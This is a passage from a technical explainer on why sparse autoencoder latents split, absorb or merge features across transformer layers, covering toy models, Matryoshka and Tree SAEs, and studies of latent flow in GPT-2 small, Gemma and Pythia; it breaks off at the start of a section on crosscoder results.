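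SAEs trained on the same prompts did not find such a pair. For two-valued attributes they tended to learn far more than two latents, most without a clear interpretation, and Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model. The sparsity arithmetic explains only part of this, because it predicts children that match real, specific features. The rest is plausibly because activations with the same attribute value still vary, and a latent can reduce reconstruction error by capturing some of that variation, whether or not the variation is meaningful.

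They also found that relative size affects which features get latents at all. In one attention head that used both names, the SAEs found many latents for the names that were correct answers but few for the repeated names, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors and retrained the SAEs, they found more latents for the repeated names.

### Absorption

Unlike in the examples so far, the specific features often cover only some of the inputs on which the general one is present. Suppose 10% of all tokens come from text about animals, including the 4% of all tokens that come from text about birds. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" have a combined L0 of 0.14. If the animal latent doesn't fire on birds and the bird latent includes the animal direction, L0 falls to 0.10.

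The general latent then remains in the dictionary but fails to fire on some inputs where its feature is present, because a more specific latent fires there and supplies the general direction itself. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the cause with four artificial features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first did, and changed nothing else. The latent for the first feature kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features. The other two latents didn't change.

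For the related pair, absorption reduces L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. The SAE used an L1 penalty, under which the reduction is smaller because the combined direction has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1, but the sum of activations still falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. The dictionary had a latent available for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't have caused the absorption.

Real SAEs develop the same gaps. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with "s". It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, latent 1085 fires, which responds to variants of "short". Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's state, to find the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 is about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as latent 6510. But it fires about five times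 as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

They then removed latent 1085 from the state and asked the model for the first letter of "short". The model's preference for "S" fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they removed only the part of latent 1085 that lay outside the probe's direction, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore using the general direction on "short" as well, even though the dictionary's general latent did not activate.

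Widening a dictionary can create such a gap. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of several widths on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably give the two general latents the same label.

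### Features with more than one dimension

Features that span more than one direction split for a different reason. For example, the days of the week can lie on a circle in a plane, each at its own angle. A latent has only one direction, so when it fires alone it can reconstruct only states along one line.

On a circle of radius 1, a single latent can reconstruct points to within an error of 0.1 over an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so covering the circle takes 32 latents if only one fires at a time. Halving the tolerated error raises the number to 63. If two latents could fire together, four of them (pointing up, down, left and right) would reproduce every point exactly.

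Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how the number grows. For a feature with $d$ dimensions and length $t$, a tolerated error $\varepsilon$, and at most $k$ latents active on the feature at once, the number of directions $N$ satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}, \qquad k < d$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. With one active latent, the exponent is $d - 1$. If the tolerated error is a tenth of the length, the last factor is 10 for a two-dimensional feature, 100 for three dimensions and 1,000 for four. The growth is exponential in the dimension. Once $k$ reaches $d$, by contrast, $d$ directions are enough if activations may be negative.

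The bound alone doesn't explain why an SAE would use just one latent at a time. It does so because this lowers the L1 penalty, as in the comma example. On a circle of radius 5, the point (4, 3) has an L1 penalty of 7 if the latents point along the two axes, and 5 if one latent points straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary containing the feature's axes and an unused latent is not a minimum of the L1 loss, because turning the unused latent towards a diagonal lowers the loss. Applying the same argument repeatedly, they conclude that training tends towards about $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$ latents, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. These latents divide a continuous range arbitrarily, and none of them needs to correspond to a specific feature.

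Their theorem assumes that the feature takes every value over some patch of the circle or sphere. The days of the week are only seven points, so seven latents can cover them however small the tolerated error. Dalili and Mahdavi report that Engels and colleagues found 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years in GPT-2. That is more than one latent per day or month, but far from exponential growth.

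Both causes can also contribute to the same split. In Bussmann and Leask's example, a single weekday latent became a separate latent for each day in a wider SAE, which seems to have lost the parent latent. If the states for the seven days share a common component and also lie on a circle around it, the wider SAE has lost the plane of the circle too, and restoring the weekday latent would recover only part of the structure.

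### Dictionaries trained to keep general latents

If the objective causes these divisions, changing it should reduce them. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct the state several times over, each time with a longer initial stretch of the same dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents in total and smaller stretches of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

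Suppose the shortest stretch in the toy model has room for only one punctuation latent. If that latent fires on commas, it leaves an error of 6. If it doesn't fire because a later latent describes commas better, the reconstruction from the shortest stretch misses the comma entirely and has an error of 25. The added error now outweighs the benefit of having one fewer active latent. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE had a latent for Lily, one for Sue, and a general female-name latent that had no gaps.

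*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child latent a parent and sets the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive, so a child can't fire in its parent's place. At layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the state better. But many Tree SAE latents never fired, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree.

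Cao and colleagues also found that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. One of their latents fires mainly on words like "today" and "morning", but it is also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires. By the usual test, the political latent counts as its child. They therefore also require both latents to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe.

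Jin and colleagues add a consistency penalty without changing the architecture. For each latent, they find the latent with the most similar decoder direction, measure the overall activation of both across a batch of tokens, and penalize the sum in proportion to the square of their similarity. In the toy model, perpendicular latents for "punctuation" and "comma" incur no penalty. If the comma latent absorbs the general direction, the similarity rises to 0.8 and the penalty applies. Distinct features sometimes have similar directions too, and Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may suppress them.

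Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with groups of directions to represent features with several dimensions. A group counts once towards sparsity however many of its directions it uses, so giving each value its own latent does not improve sparsity. In their SAE for GPT-2 small, one group of six vectors responds to days, months, years and seasons, for which the ordinary SAE had 35 latents. The group still separates these categories, but a researcher has to work out what each position within it means.

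The table compares ordinary and modified SAEs from the same experiments. The absorption rates are for latents that detect first letters. The KL score measures how closely the model's predictions match its original ones when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and 1 is the best score.

| Change | Model and layer | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, L0 = 40 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.49 → 0.05 | variance explained 72% → 70% |
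| Matryoshka, L0 = 100 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.19 → 0.04 | KL score 0.962 → 0.960 |
| Consistency penalty, L0 = 100 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.19 → 0.07 | KL score 0.962 → 0.963 |
| Groups of directions | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 0.11 → 0.05 | variance explained 99.3% → 98.9% |

Jin and colleagues write that their method has the best absorption in the L0 = 100 comparison, but they measured lower absorption for the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also loses little reconstruction quality, though training it took about 50% longer in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments.

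The ordinary SAEs in the first three rows have the same design and width and come from the same layer, but absorption falls from 0.49 at an L0 of 40 to 0.19 at an L0 of 100. The number of latents needed for each first letter also falls, from three to about 1.1. The training texts differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

Loosening the sparsity limit too far can also divide features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested a related dictionary made of three-dimensional blocks on 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Four features were present at a time. With four active blocks, the dictionary recovered the features much better than an ordinary SAE of the same size, but it still divided some of the curved ones, usually between two blocks.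 With eight active blocks, it divided every feature, presumably because using a second block for one feature no longer displaced a block needed for another.

The dictionary divided different features across ten runs that differed only in their starting weights, and every feature had a block to itself in at least one run. The splits therefore came from the course of training, not from features that were impossible to represent whole. Jerpelea and Ananthram then added a rule that stops overlapping blocks from firing together and eventually gives a shared feature to one of them. With this rule, the dictionary recovered 90% of features well, up from 77%.

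### When a different objective removes a split

Suppose an ordinary SAE at layer 5 has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, while a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same states has all four. The first SAE's training objective must be why it lacks the general latent, so its absence is no evidence that the model had stopped representing punctuation in general by layer 5. Bussmann and colleagues make the same point more broadly, calling splitting and absorption artefacts of short-sighted training objectives.

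The new objective has its own bias, so a punctuation latent doesn't show that the model uses punctuation as a unit. Suppose the shared component in the toy model were only 1, making the state on a comma (1, 3, 0, 0). With room for one latent, a general punctuation latent leaves a squared error of 6 on every mark. A latent for commas alone leaves 0 on commas and 10 on each of the other marks, which averages 6.7 across all the marks. The smallest prefix of a Matryoshka SAE would therefore tend to contain a punctuation latent even though the marks have little in common. To test whether the model uses the general direction, one has to change the state along that direction and observe the output, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short".

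A model can also compute something new between two layers even if no parent latent is replaced by its children. In one version of the toy model, the state is (4, 1, 1, 1) on every punctuation mark at layer 4, and the marks become distinguishable only at layer 5. Matryoshka SAEs could have a punctuation latent at both layers, so the parent would remain even though the model had computed which mark was which between them.

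Persistence across dictionary sizes does not make a split more reliable evidence of refinement. Jerpelea and Ananthram designed each of their curved features to be a single feature, but some stayed split in dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks.

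## How a transformer layer can divide a broad feature

The model itself can also divide a feature between two layers. Suppose the SAE for the state entering layer 4 has one latent for the word "charge", and the SAE for the state entering layer 5 has separate latents for legal and electric charges. Attention in layer 4 may have brought in the context that distinguishes the two meanings, or the MLP may have combined the word with context that was already there. Layer 4 may also have done neither, and the split may reflect only a difference between the two dictionaries.

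In the examples below, the state has five numbers, which stand for the word "charge", a legal context, a physics context, "legal charge" as a unit, and "electric charge" as a unit.

### Context that attention brings in

At the embedding, "charge" has the same state in "murder charge" and "electric charge", apart from its position. An MLP cannot separate the two uses because it processes each token alone and gets the same input both times. An attention head can copy some information from the previous word into the state at "charge".

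Before the layer, the state is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in both phrases. The head adds (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) after "murder" and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) after "electric", so the states become (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The later SAE can have a latent along each of these. The model has refined the feature, since an SAE of any width at the earlier layer would receive identical vectors for the two phrases and could not separate their meanings.

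Models like GPT-2 attend only to earlier tokens. In "a charge of murder", the state at "charge" can't contain anything from "murder", so a latent for legal charges can fire there only if the preceding text suggests a legal context.

### A conjunction that an MLP computes

Now suppose an earlier layer has already brought in the context, so the state for "murder charge" is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) on entering the layer. The word and the legal context are both there, but nothing stands for their combination. A single MLP neuron can compute it as

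$$\text{ReLU}(\text{word} + \text{context} - 1)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Token | Word | Legal context | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charge" in a legal text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "charge" elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another word in a legal text | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another word elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the neuron writes its output to the fourth number, the state becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), and later layers can read "legal charge" directly.

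The MLP has made the combination easier to read without adding information, since the combination could already be worked out from the word and the context. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference with two definitions. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the state is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. It is linearly represented, in the paper's stricter sense, if some weighted sum plus a constant is within a small error of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent.

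Before the MLP, "legal charge" is only separable. The sum of word and context is 2 on legal charges and at most 1 elsewhere, so a cut-off of 1.5 works. But any weighted sum plus a constant, $r$, satisfies

$$r(1,1) - r(1,0) - r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0$$

whereas the same expression for the conjunction equals 1. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. After the MLP, the readout is exact.

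This matters because later layers can't reliably compute with features that are merely separable. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be separable while their conjunction isn't, even after another MLP.

A real MLP has too few neurons to give every pair of features its own, since 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues construct a network in which each neuron responds when at least two features from a random subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "charge" and "legal context" gives a good estimate of the conjunction, as long as few features are active at once. The number of neurons needed grows only as about $m^{2/3}$ for $m$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a toy network trained on the same task learns a dense solution, in which each conjunction is spread across all the neurons.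 A search for a single neuron that divides "charge" could therefore fail even if the MLP does divide it.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights almost always makes all pairwise conjunctions of sparse features linearly readable. So a conjunction may become readable after an MLP even if the model never learned to compute it and no later layer uses it. A latent's label is weak evidence that the model learned or uses the conjunction. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), automatic interpretability scores don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

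### A split that only the later dictionary makes

Finally, suppose the state for "murder charge" is already (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) before the layer, and the layer adds nothing relevant. The earlier SAE has one latent for "charge" and the later one has two, perhaps because the later SAE had a spare latent.

In the idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues describe, the children also keep the parent's decoder direction. Together they contribute exactly what the parent did, so the reconstruction doesn't improve. The encoder must still find something in the state that distinguishes the inputs.

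| | Attention brings in context | MLP computes the conjunction | Layer adds nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murder charge", before | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| "electric charge", before | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| "murder charge", after | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| "electric charge", after | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
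| Could an SAE separate the meanings before the layer? | no | yes | yes |
| Best worst-case error of a linear readout of "legal charge" before the layer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

One layer can do several of these things, since its attention block runs before its MLP and the dictionaries differ anyway.

A layer can also change how broadly a latent fires for reasons that seem unrelated to such a distinction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) takes an SAE trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and applies it, unchanged, to other layers. The SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7, 25% at layer 9 and 138% at layer 10, which is worse than always guessing the average state. One latent fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 and on 84–99% at layer 10.

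At layer 6, another latent fired on all of the first 40 tokens of a text, so latents that respond to early tokens looked like its children. At layer 8, it fired on only 6–38% of those tokens, and its former children mostly fired without it. The dictionary was the same throughout, so the parent-child pattern disappeared because the state had changed, presumably by shifting relative to the parent latent's direction and threshold.

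### The encoder can compute the conjunction first

An SAE can list "legal charge" before the model has computed it, because an SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, like a neuron in an MLP. With weights of 1 on the word and the context and a bias of −1, the encoder computes the same conjunction.

Sparsity rewards such a latent. Three latents are enough to describe the word and the legal context with at most one active at a time:

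| Latent | Encoder | Decoder direction (word, context) |
|---|---|---|
| "charge" outside legal text | ReLU(word − context) | (1, 0) |
| Legal text without "charge" | ReLU(context − word) | (0, 1) |
| "charge" in legal text | ReLU(word + context − 1) | (1, 1) |

The reconstruction is exact in all four cases. The negative weights turn off the first two latents when word and context occur together. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* describes the same arrangement and argues that an SAE may learn it instead of using the third latent for an unrelated third feature, depending on how common the features are and how strong the sparsity penalty is.

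This method works less well if features vary in strength. If "charge" appears at strength 2 with no legal context, the encoder for the combination gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and fires when it shouldn't. An MLP neuron with the same weights also fires, so this error doesn't help distinguish the two.

The Apollo Research essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. "Legal charge" can be only a feature of the activations at layer 4 and become a feature of the model at layer 5. It may never become one if later layers always read the word and the context separately. The essay argues that adjusting the sparsity penalty probably won't separate the two kinds of feature, because looking at the activations alone doesn't show what later layers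 read from them.

An SAE at layer 4 may already have separate features for a word's two meanings, even if the model doesn't combine the word with its context until the next MLP. Comparing the dictionaries before and after that MLP would then show no split, even though the model had combined them there. If the layer 4 SAE lacks those separate features, a split appears, but it would also have appeared if the model had combined word and context much earlier. The distinction is unavailable to every possible dictionary only when attention has not yet brought in the context.

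### Tracing latents through GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues made the most direct study of how latents change from layer to layer. They used a separate SAE with 24,576 latents for the state entering each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and ran the model on 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used four measures of similarity to compare every latent with every latent in the next layer, more than 6 billion pairs.

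The table applies the measures to an idealised split in which the earlier latent fires on 300 tokens and the later one on 100 of those. For simplicity, each latent is either on or off.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | how closely the two activations follow a straight-line relationship | 0.58 |
| Jaccard similarity | tokens on which both fire, as a share of those on which at least one does | 0.33 |
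| Sufficiency | how often the later latent fired when the earlier one did | 0.33 |
| Necessity | how often the earlier latent fired when the later one did | 1.00 |

For the last three measures, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as firing only if it reached at least 20% of its highest activation, because the latents' scales differ widely.

Balcells and colleagues then sorted latents by Pearson correlation with a threshold of 0.95. A latent is passed through if at least one latent in the next layer correlates with it that strongly, and disappears if none does. A latent appears if no latent in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% late in the model. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, which the model then drops from the residual stream.

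This figure can rise even if only the dictionary has changed, so it does not measure how much the model computes. In the idealised split, no child correlates with its parent at more than 0.58, so the measure counts one latent that disappears and three that appear. To reach the 0.95 threshold, a single child would have to cover about 90% of its parent's tokens. Merges and chance differences in training also add to the count. To interpret it, one would need to know how many latents pass the same threshold between two SAEs trained at a single layer. Existing figures for same-layer matches range from 30%, for SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their starting weights, to the 94% that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but neither uses this threshold.

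#### Where the vanished latents went

A latent might disappear because the next SAE has no latent for a feature that is still in the model. The feature should then appear in the next SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues took tokens on which a vanished latent had been active, subtracted the next SAE's reconstruction from the next layer's state, and measured how far the remainder pointed along the old latent's direction. If the feature had survived without a latent, this measurement should have increased with the old latent's activation.

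They found no sign of this and conclude that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they have split or merged. This result doesn't establish that the features no longer exist. Suppose "charge" disappears and the later SAE has latents along (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Both include the direction for the word, so nothing along it remains in the error. But the state still contains the word at full strength, and a later layer can read it.

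The choice of latents further limits the check, making its result more informative about merging than about splitting. For this test, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as vanished if its necessity was below 0.4 with every latent in the next layer. A parent that splits cleanly has a necessity of 1 with each child, so the test leaves it out. The test does include a latent that merges with two equally common ones, because its necessity with the resulting general latent is 0.33.

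#### Families of latents

Balcells and colleagues also built a graph linking similar latents in neighbouring layers. They used the standard Louvain and Leiden algorithms to find communities, which are groups of latents with many links to each other and few to the rest of the graph. Many communities were chains with one latent per layer. In others, each layer had several latents with similar directions that fired on related words. Some of these communities began with a latent that fired on a word such as "evidence" or "special" in many contexts, and in later layers had latents that fired on the same word in mutually exclusive contexts. Other latents behaved like AND or OR combinations of earlier ones.

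*Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, the team's own summary, explains that they found the specialising latents by counting which earlier latent was most often active at the same time as each later one. This is effectively a search for high necessity, which is a good way to find parents. But it can't show whether the model caused a split, because necessity is high for every child either way. The paper also presents specialisation through examples, so it's hard to tell how common it is.

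#### The limits of the study

Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that two latents can correlate because they respond to the same text through unrelated mechanisms, although their ablation check suggests that strongly correlated latents often affect one another. They also acknowledge that most latents fire so rarely that two of them seldom fire together in a sample of 10 million tokens. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer. However, a run with 100 million tokens gave almost the same correlations, differing by about 0.0002 on average.

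GPT-3.5's descriptions of the latents are also unreliable. It described one latent as being about padding and cushioning, but the latent fires on "pad" and "pads". The descriptions also influenced the numerical results, because an experimenter chose the threshold of 0.95 by looking at pairs of latents with their descriptions and judging whether each pair had the same meaning.

They also have no theory of how specialisation happens. They suggest comparing the decoder direction of a general latent with that of its specialised successor to find out how the model represents the specific context. This could help, because if the early SAE has averaged over two existing meanings, its "charge" latent should already point partly towards what distinguishes each one. But in the toy model of punctuation, the general state (4, 1, 1, 1) gives the early latent the same direction as an average over the three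 marks would, so the comparison can't always distinguish a general state from an average.

### Results from newer models

GPT-2 small is a very old model, and later studies have covered only parts of this topic. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* examines where SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B come from. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, the method finds the latent with the most similar direction in each of three other SAEs, which are trained on the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the match in the earlier residual stream is active on a token, the latent was probably carried over. If the attention or MLP match is active too, the layer probably processed it. If the attention or MLP match is active without the residual match, the latent is probably new.

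The researchers applied this to five tokens from each of 250 texts in four datasets. In the first six layers, the origin of many latents was unclear. The share of latents that were carried over began to rise around layer 16, and the share that came only from the MLP fell after layer 18. They conclude that later layers create fewer new features, which seems to contradict the 80% turnover late in GPT-2 small.

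The models and datasets differ, but the definitions could explain much of the gap. Suppose a late latent (the child) covers one context of a broader latent (the parent) in the previous layer. The child fails Balcells and colleagues' test because it fires on too few of the parent's tokens. But the parent is active whenever the child is, so if it also has the most similar direction, the child would count as carried over under the Gemma study's definition. Both results could therefore be right if latents keep dividing in late layers. Nobody has yet tested this by applying both definitions to the same SAEs.

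Matches with attention outputs were rare in the Gemma study, which is surprising if attention is largely responsible for separating meanings. The researchers caution that the attention SAEs, which they trained themselves, may be the cause, though they saw a somewhat similar pattern with an independent set of SAEs for Llama.

More direct evidence on what MLPs do comes from Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for triples made up of a latent $s$ in the state before a layer, a latent $u$ in the MLP's output and a latent $t$ in the state after it. Each triple gets the score

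$$\frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{std}(t)}$$

where $E[t \mid s,u]$ is the average activation of $t$ when $s$ and $u$ are both active, and $\text{std}(t)$ is its standard deviation. If $s$ and $u$ occur independently and their effects simply add up, the score is zero. It is positive if $t$ responds mainly to the combination.

For layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, Droste and colleagues found 262,735 candidate triples. When they removed $u$ from the MLP's output, $t$ changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In a smaller experiment they removed $s$ instead, and $u$ changed by at least that much in 3,765 of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs. So an existing latent often influences the MLP's output, and that output influences a latent in the next state. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, 12,139 of 30,000 top-ranked triples showed strong effects.

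The threshold of two standard deviations is low for a latent that rarely fires. If a latent fires at strength 1 on one token in a thousand, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.03, so a change of 0.06 is enough. Droste and colleagues also did not test whether $t$ is a narrower version of $s$. Their results show that MLPs contribute to later latents in the way the "charge" example requires, but not how often this divides a broad latent.

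The rate of turnover also depends heavily on the model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched latents across layers by decoder direction in a transformer trained on single-cell data. Only 2–3% of the latents at any layer had a match in the next.

### Evidence that latents become more specific with depth

Several studies compare layers without linking individual latents. The clearest of these on word meanings is *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025). They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" meaning outer space and "space" meaning a gap between teeth. The word had the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They recorded which latent fired most strongly on the word in each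 sentence.

In GPT-2 small, different meanings activated different latents more often from about layer 6 onwards. Within layer 4, SAEs trained on the attention output separated meanings much more often than those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream. Both results are consistent with attention gradually bringing in context.

However, wider dictionaries also improved overall accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues varied the width from 8 to 128 times the size of the model's state, and accuracy rose until the ratio reached about 64. Depth and width therefore affect this test in the same direction. The SAEs at deeper layers also had a higher L0 and a larger reconstruction error. An SAE that activates at random would do extremely well at giving different meanings different latents. This raises a concern about the attention result, because SAEs on the attention output scored worse on a combined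 measure that also rewards giving the same meaning the same latent.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that latents in early layers most often respond to single tokens, while those in later layers more often respond to pairs of tokens. It attributes this to attention, which by then has probably gathered information from other positions. A latent for the pair "electric charge" is narrower than one for "charge", so this trend alone could make many latents look specialised, even if the model does no deeper analysis of meaning.

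Languages show a different pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B for ones specific to one of 15 languages. To qualify, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in any other. They found 540, mostly in the middle and late layers, and saw similar trends in Gemma 2. Latents shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

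Each layer's SAE had the same width and the same number of active latents, so the trend isn't due to a nominally larger dictionary in later layers. The SAEs reconstructed the MLPs' outputs, so the results concern what each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream, not what has accumulated there. Suppressing the latents for one language made the model worse at predicting that language, with relatively little effect on the others, so these latents aren't just a by-product of the dictionary.

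Andrylie and colleagues favour the view that early layers convert text into representations shared across languages, and late layers convert the result back into the output language. On this view, the late latents are language-specific because of what the model is about to write. The model is probably not dividing a broad feature as it understands the text better, since any language model can tell Thai from French at the first token.

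*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives a more general reason for this caution. It tested 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and scored how well each one described the input and how strongly it promoted particular outputs. In the first half of the model, latents tended to score high on input and close to zero on output. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. A narrow late latent may therefore stand for a particular next word and have a different role from an earlier latent that fires on the same tokens, even though the two would look like parent and child in a graph of activations.

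### Refinement spread over several layers

Each example with "charge" assumed that one layer makes the whole change. But every block adds to the residual stream, so several layers can build up the same component through small additions. The middle layers of Gemma 2 might contain these partly built features, since latents there had low input and output scores.

Suppose two meanings of "charge" are equally common, with states (1, $c$, 0) and (1, 0, $c$), and each of four layers increases $c$ by 0.25. A single latent along the average, (1, $c$/2, $c$/2), leaves a squared error of $c^2/2$ on every occurrence, while two latents leave none. Suppose also that the SAE could use the extra latent elsewhere to reduce squared error by 0.30 per token on the same number of tokens.

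| After layer | $c$ | Error saved by a second "charge" latent | Latents for "charge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

The dictionaries show a sudden split at the fourth layer, although all four layers contributed equally. Removing the fourth layer's contribution would bring back the single latent and seem to confirm that this layer had divided the feature. But $c$ would still be 0.75, which may be enough for the rest of the model to distinguish the two meanings.

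## How a layer merges specific features into a general one

Layers can also merge features, which is the reverse of splitting. If the state entering a layer has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, the layer's MLP can write the same direction in response to any of them. Later layers can then read "punctuation" from that one direction.

### One direction for several inputs

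Suppose the marks in the toy model have nothing in common at first. The state is (0, 3, 0, 0) on a comma, (0, 0, 3, 0) on a full stop and (0, 0, 0, 3) on a question mark. An MLP neuron with a weight of 1 on each of the last three numbers outputs 3 on every mark. If its output weight on the first number is 4/3, it adds (4, 0, 0, 0) to each state, and the comma's state becomes (4, 3, 0, 0), as in the earlier examples. The cosine similarity between the states for any two marks rises from 0 to 0.64. Later layers can still tell the marks apart because the last three numbers haven't changed.

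A plain sum works here because a token can be only one mark at a time. If the inputs can occur together, as "prices", "banks" and "taxes" can in a text about money, the sum goes above 1 and the MLP needs a second neuron to correct it. With $s$ as the number of inputs present, an exact OR is

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$$

| Inputs present | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
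| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When two inputs can occur together, no weighted sum plus a constant can do this exactly. The worst-case error is at least 0.25, the same bound as for the conjunction "legal charge". When the inputs never occur together, their sum is already exact before the MLP. The MLP then makes the general feature larger and gives it its own direction, but a linear readout could have found the feature without the MLP.

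The added size affects what an SAE learns when it has room for only one punctuation latent. Before the layer, a general latent leaves a squared error of 6 on every mark. A latent for commas alone also leaves 6 on average and fires a third as often, so sparsity favours it. After the layer, the general latent still leaves 6, but the comma latent leaves 16.7 on average. An SAE with room for three latents can reconstruct every mark exactly, using one latent for each, both before and after the layer, and the sparsity penalty discourages it from adding a general one. A model can therefore merge features without changing which latents the SAE learns.

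Researchers described this kind of merging in an image classifier before anyone trained SAEs on language models. *Zoom In* (2020) traces two mirrored pathways through InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast. Both then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The network mostly separates the two cases before joining them, instead of detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, though some connections do bypass the two pathways. Because of the inhibition, these neurons partly compute an exclusive OR, responding more to one case or the other than to both at once.

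### New latents in an MLP's output

Lindsey and colleagues looked for something similar in a language model. They trained a crosscoder on the state before an MLP and the MLP's output, rather than on the residual stream at every layer. They masked the encoder so that it read only the state before the MLP, but the decoder had to reconstruct both. The relative lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors indicate whether it matters more for reconstructing the state before the MLP or the MLP's output.

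The latents fell into three clear groups:

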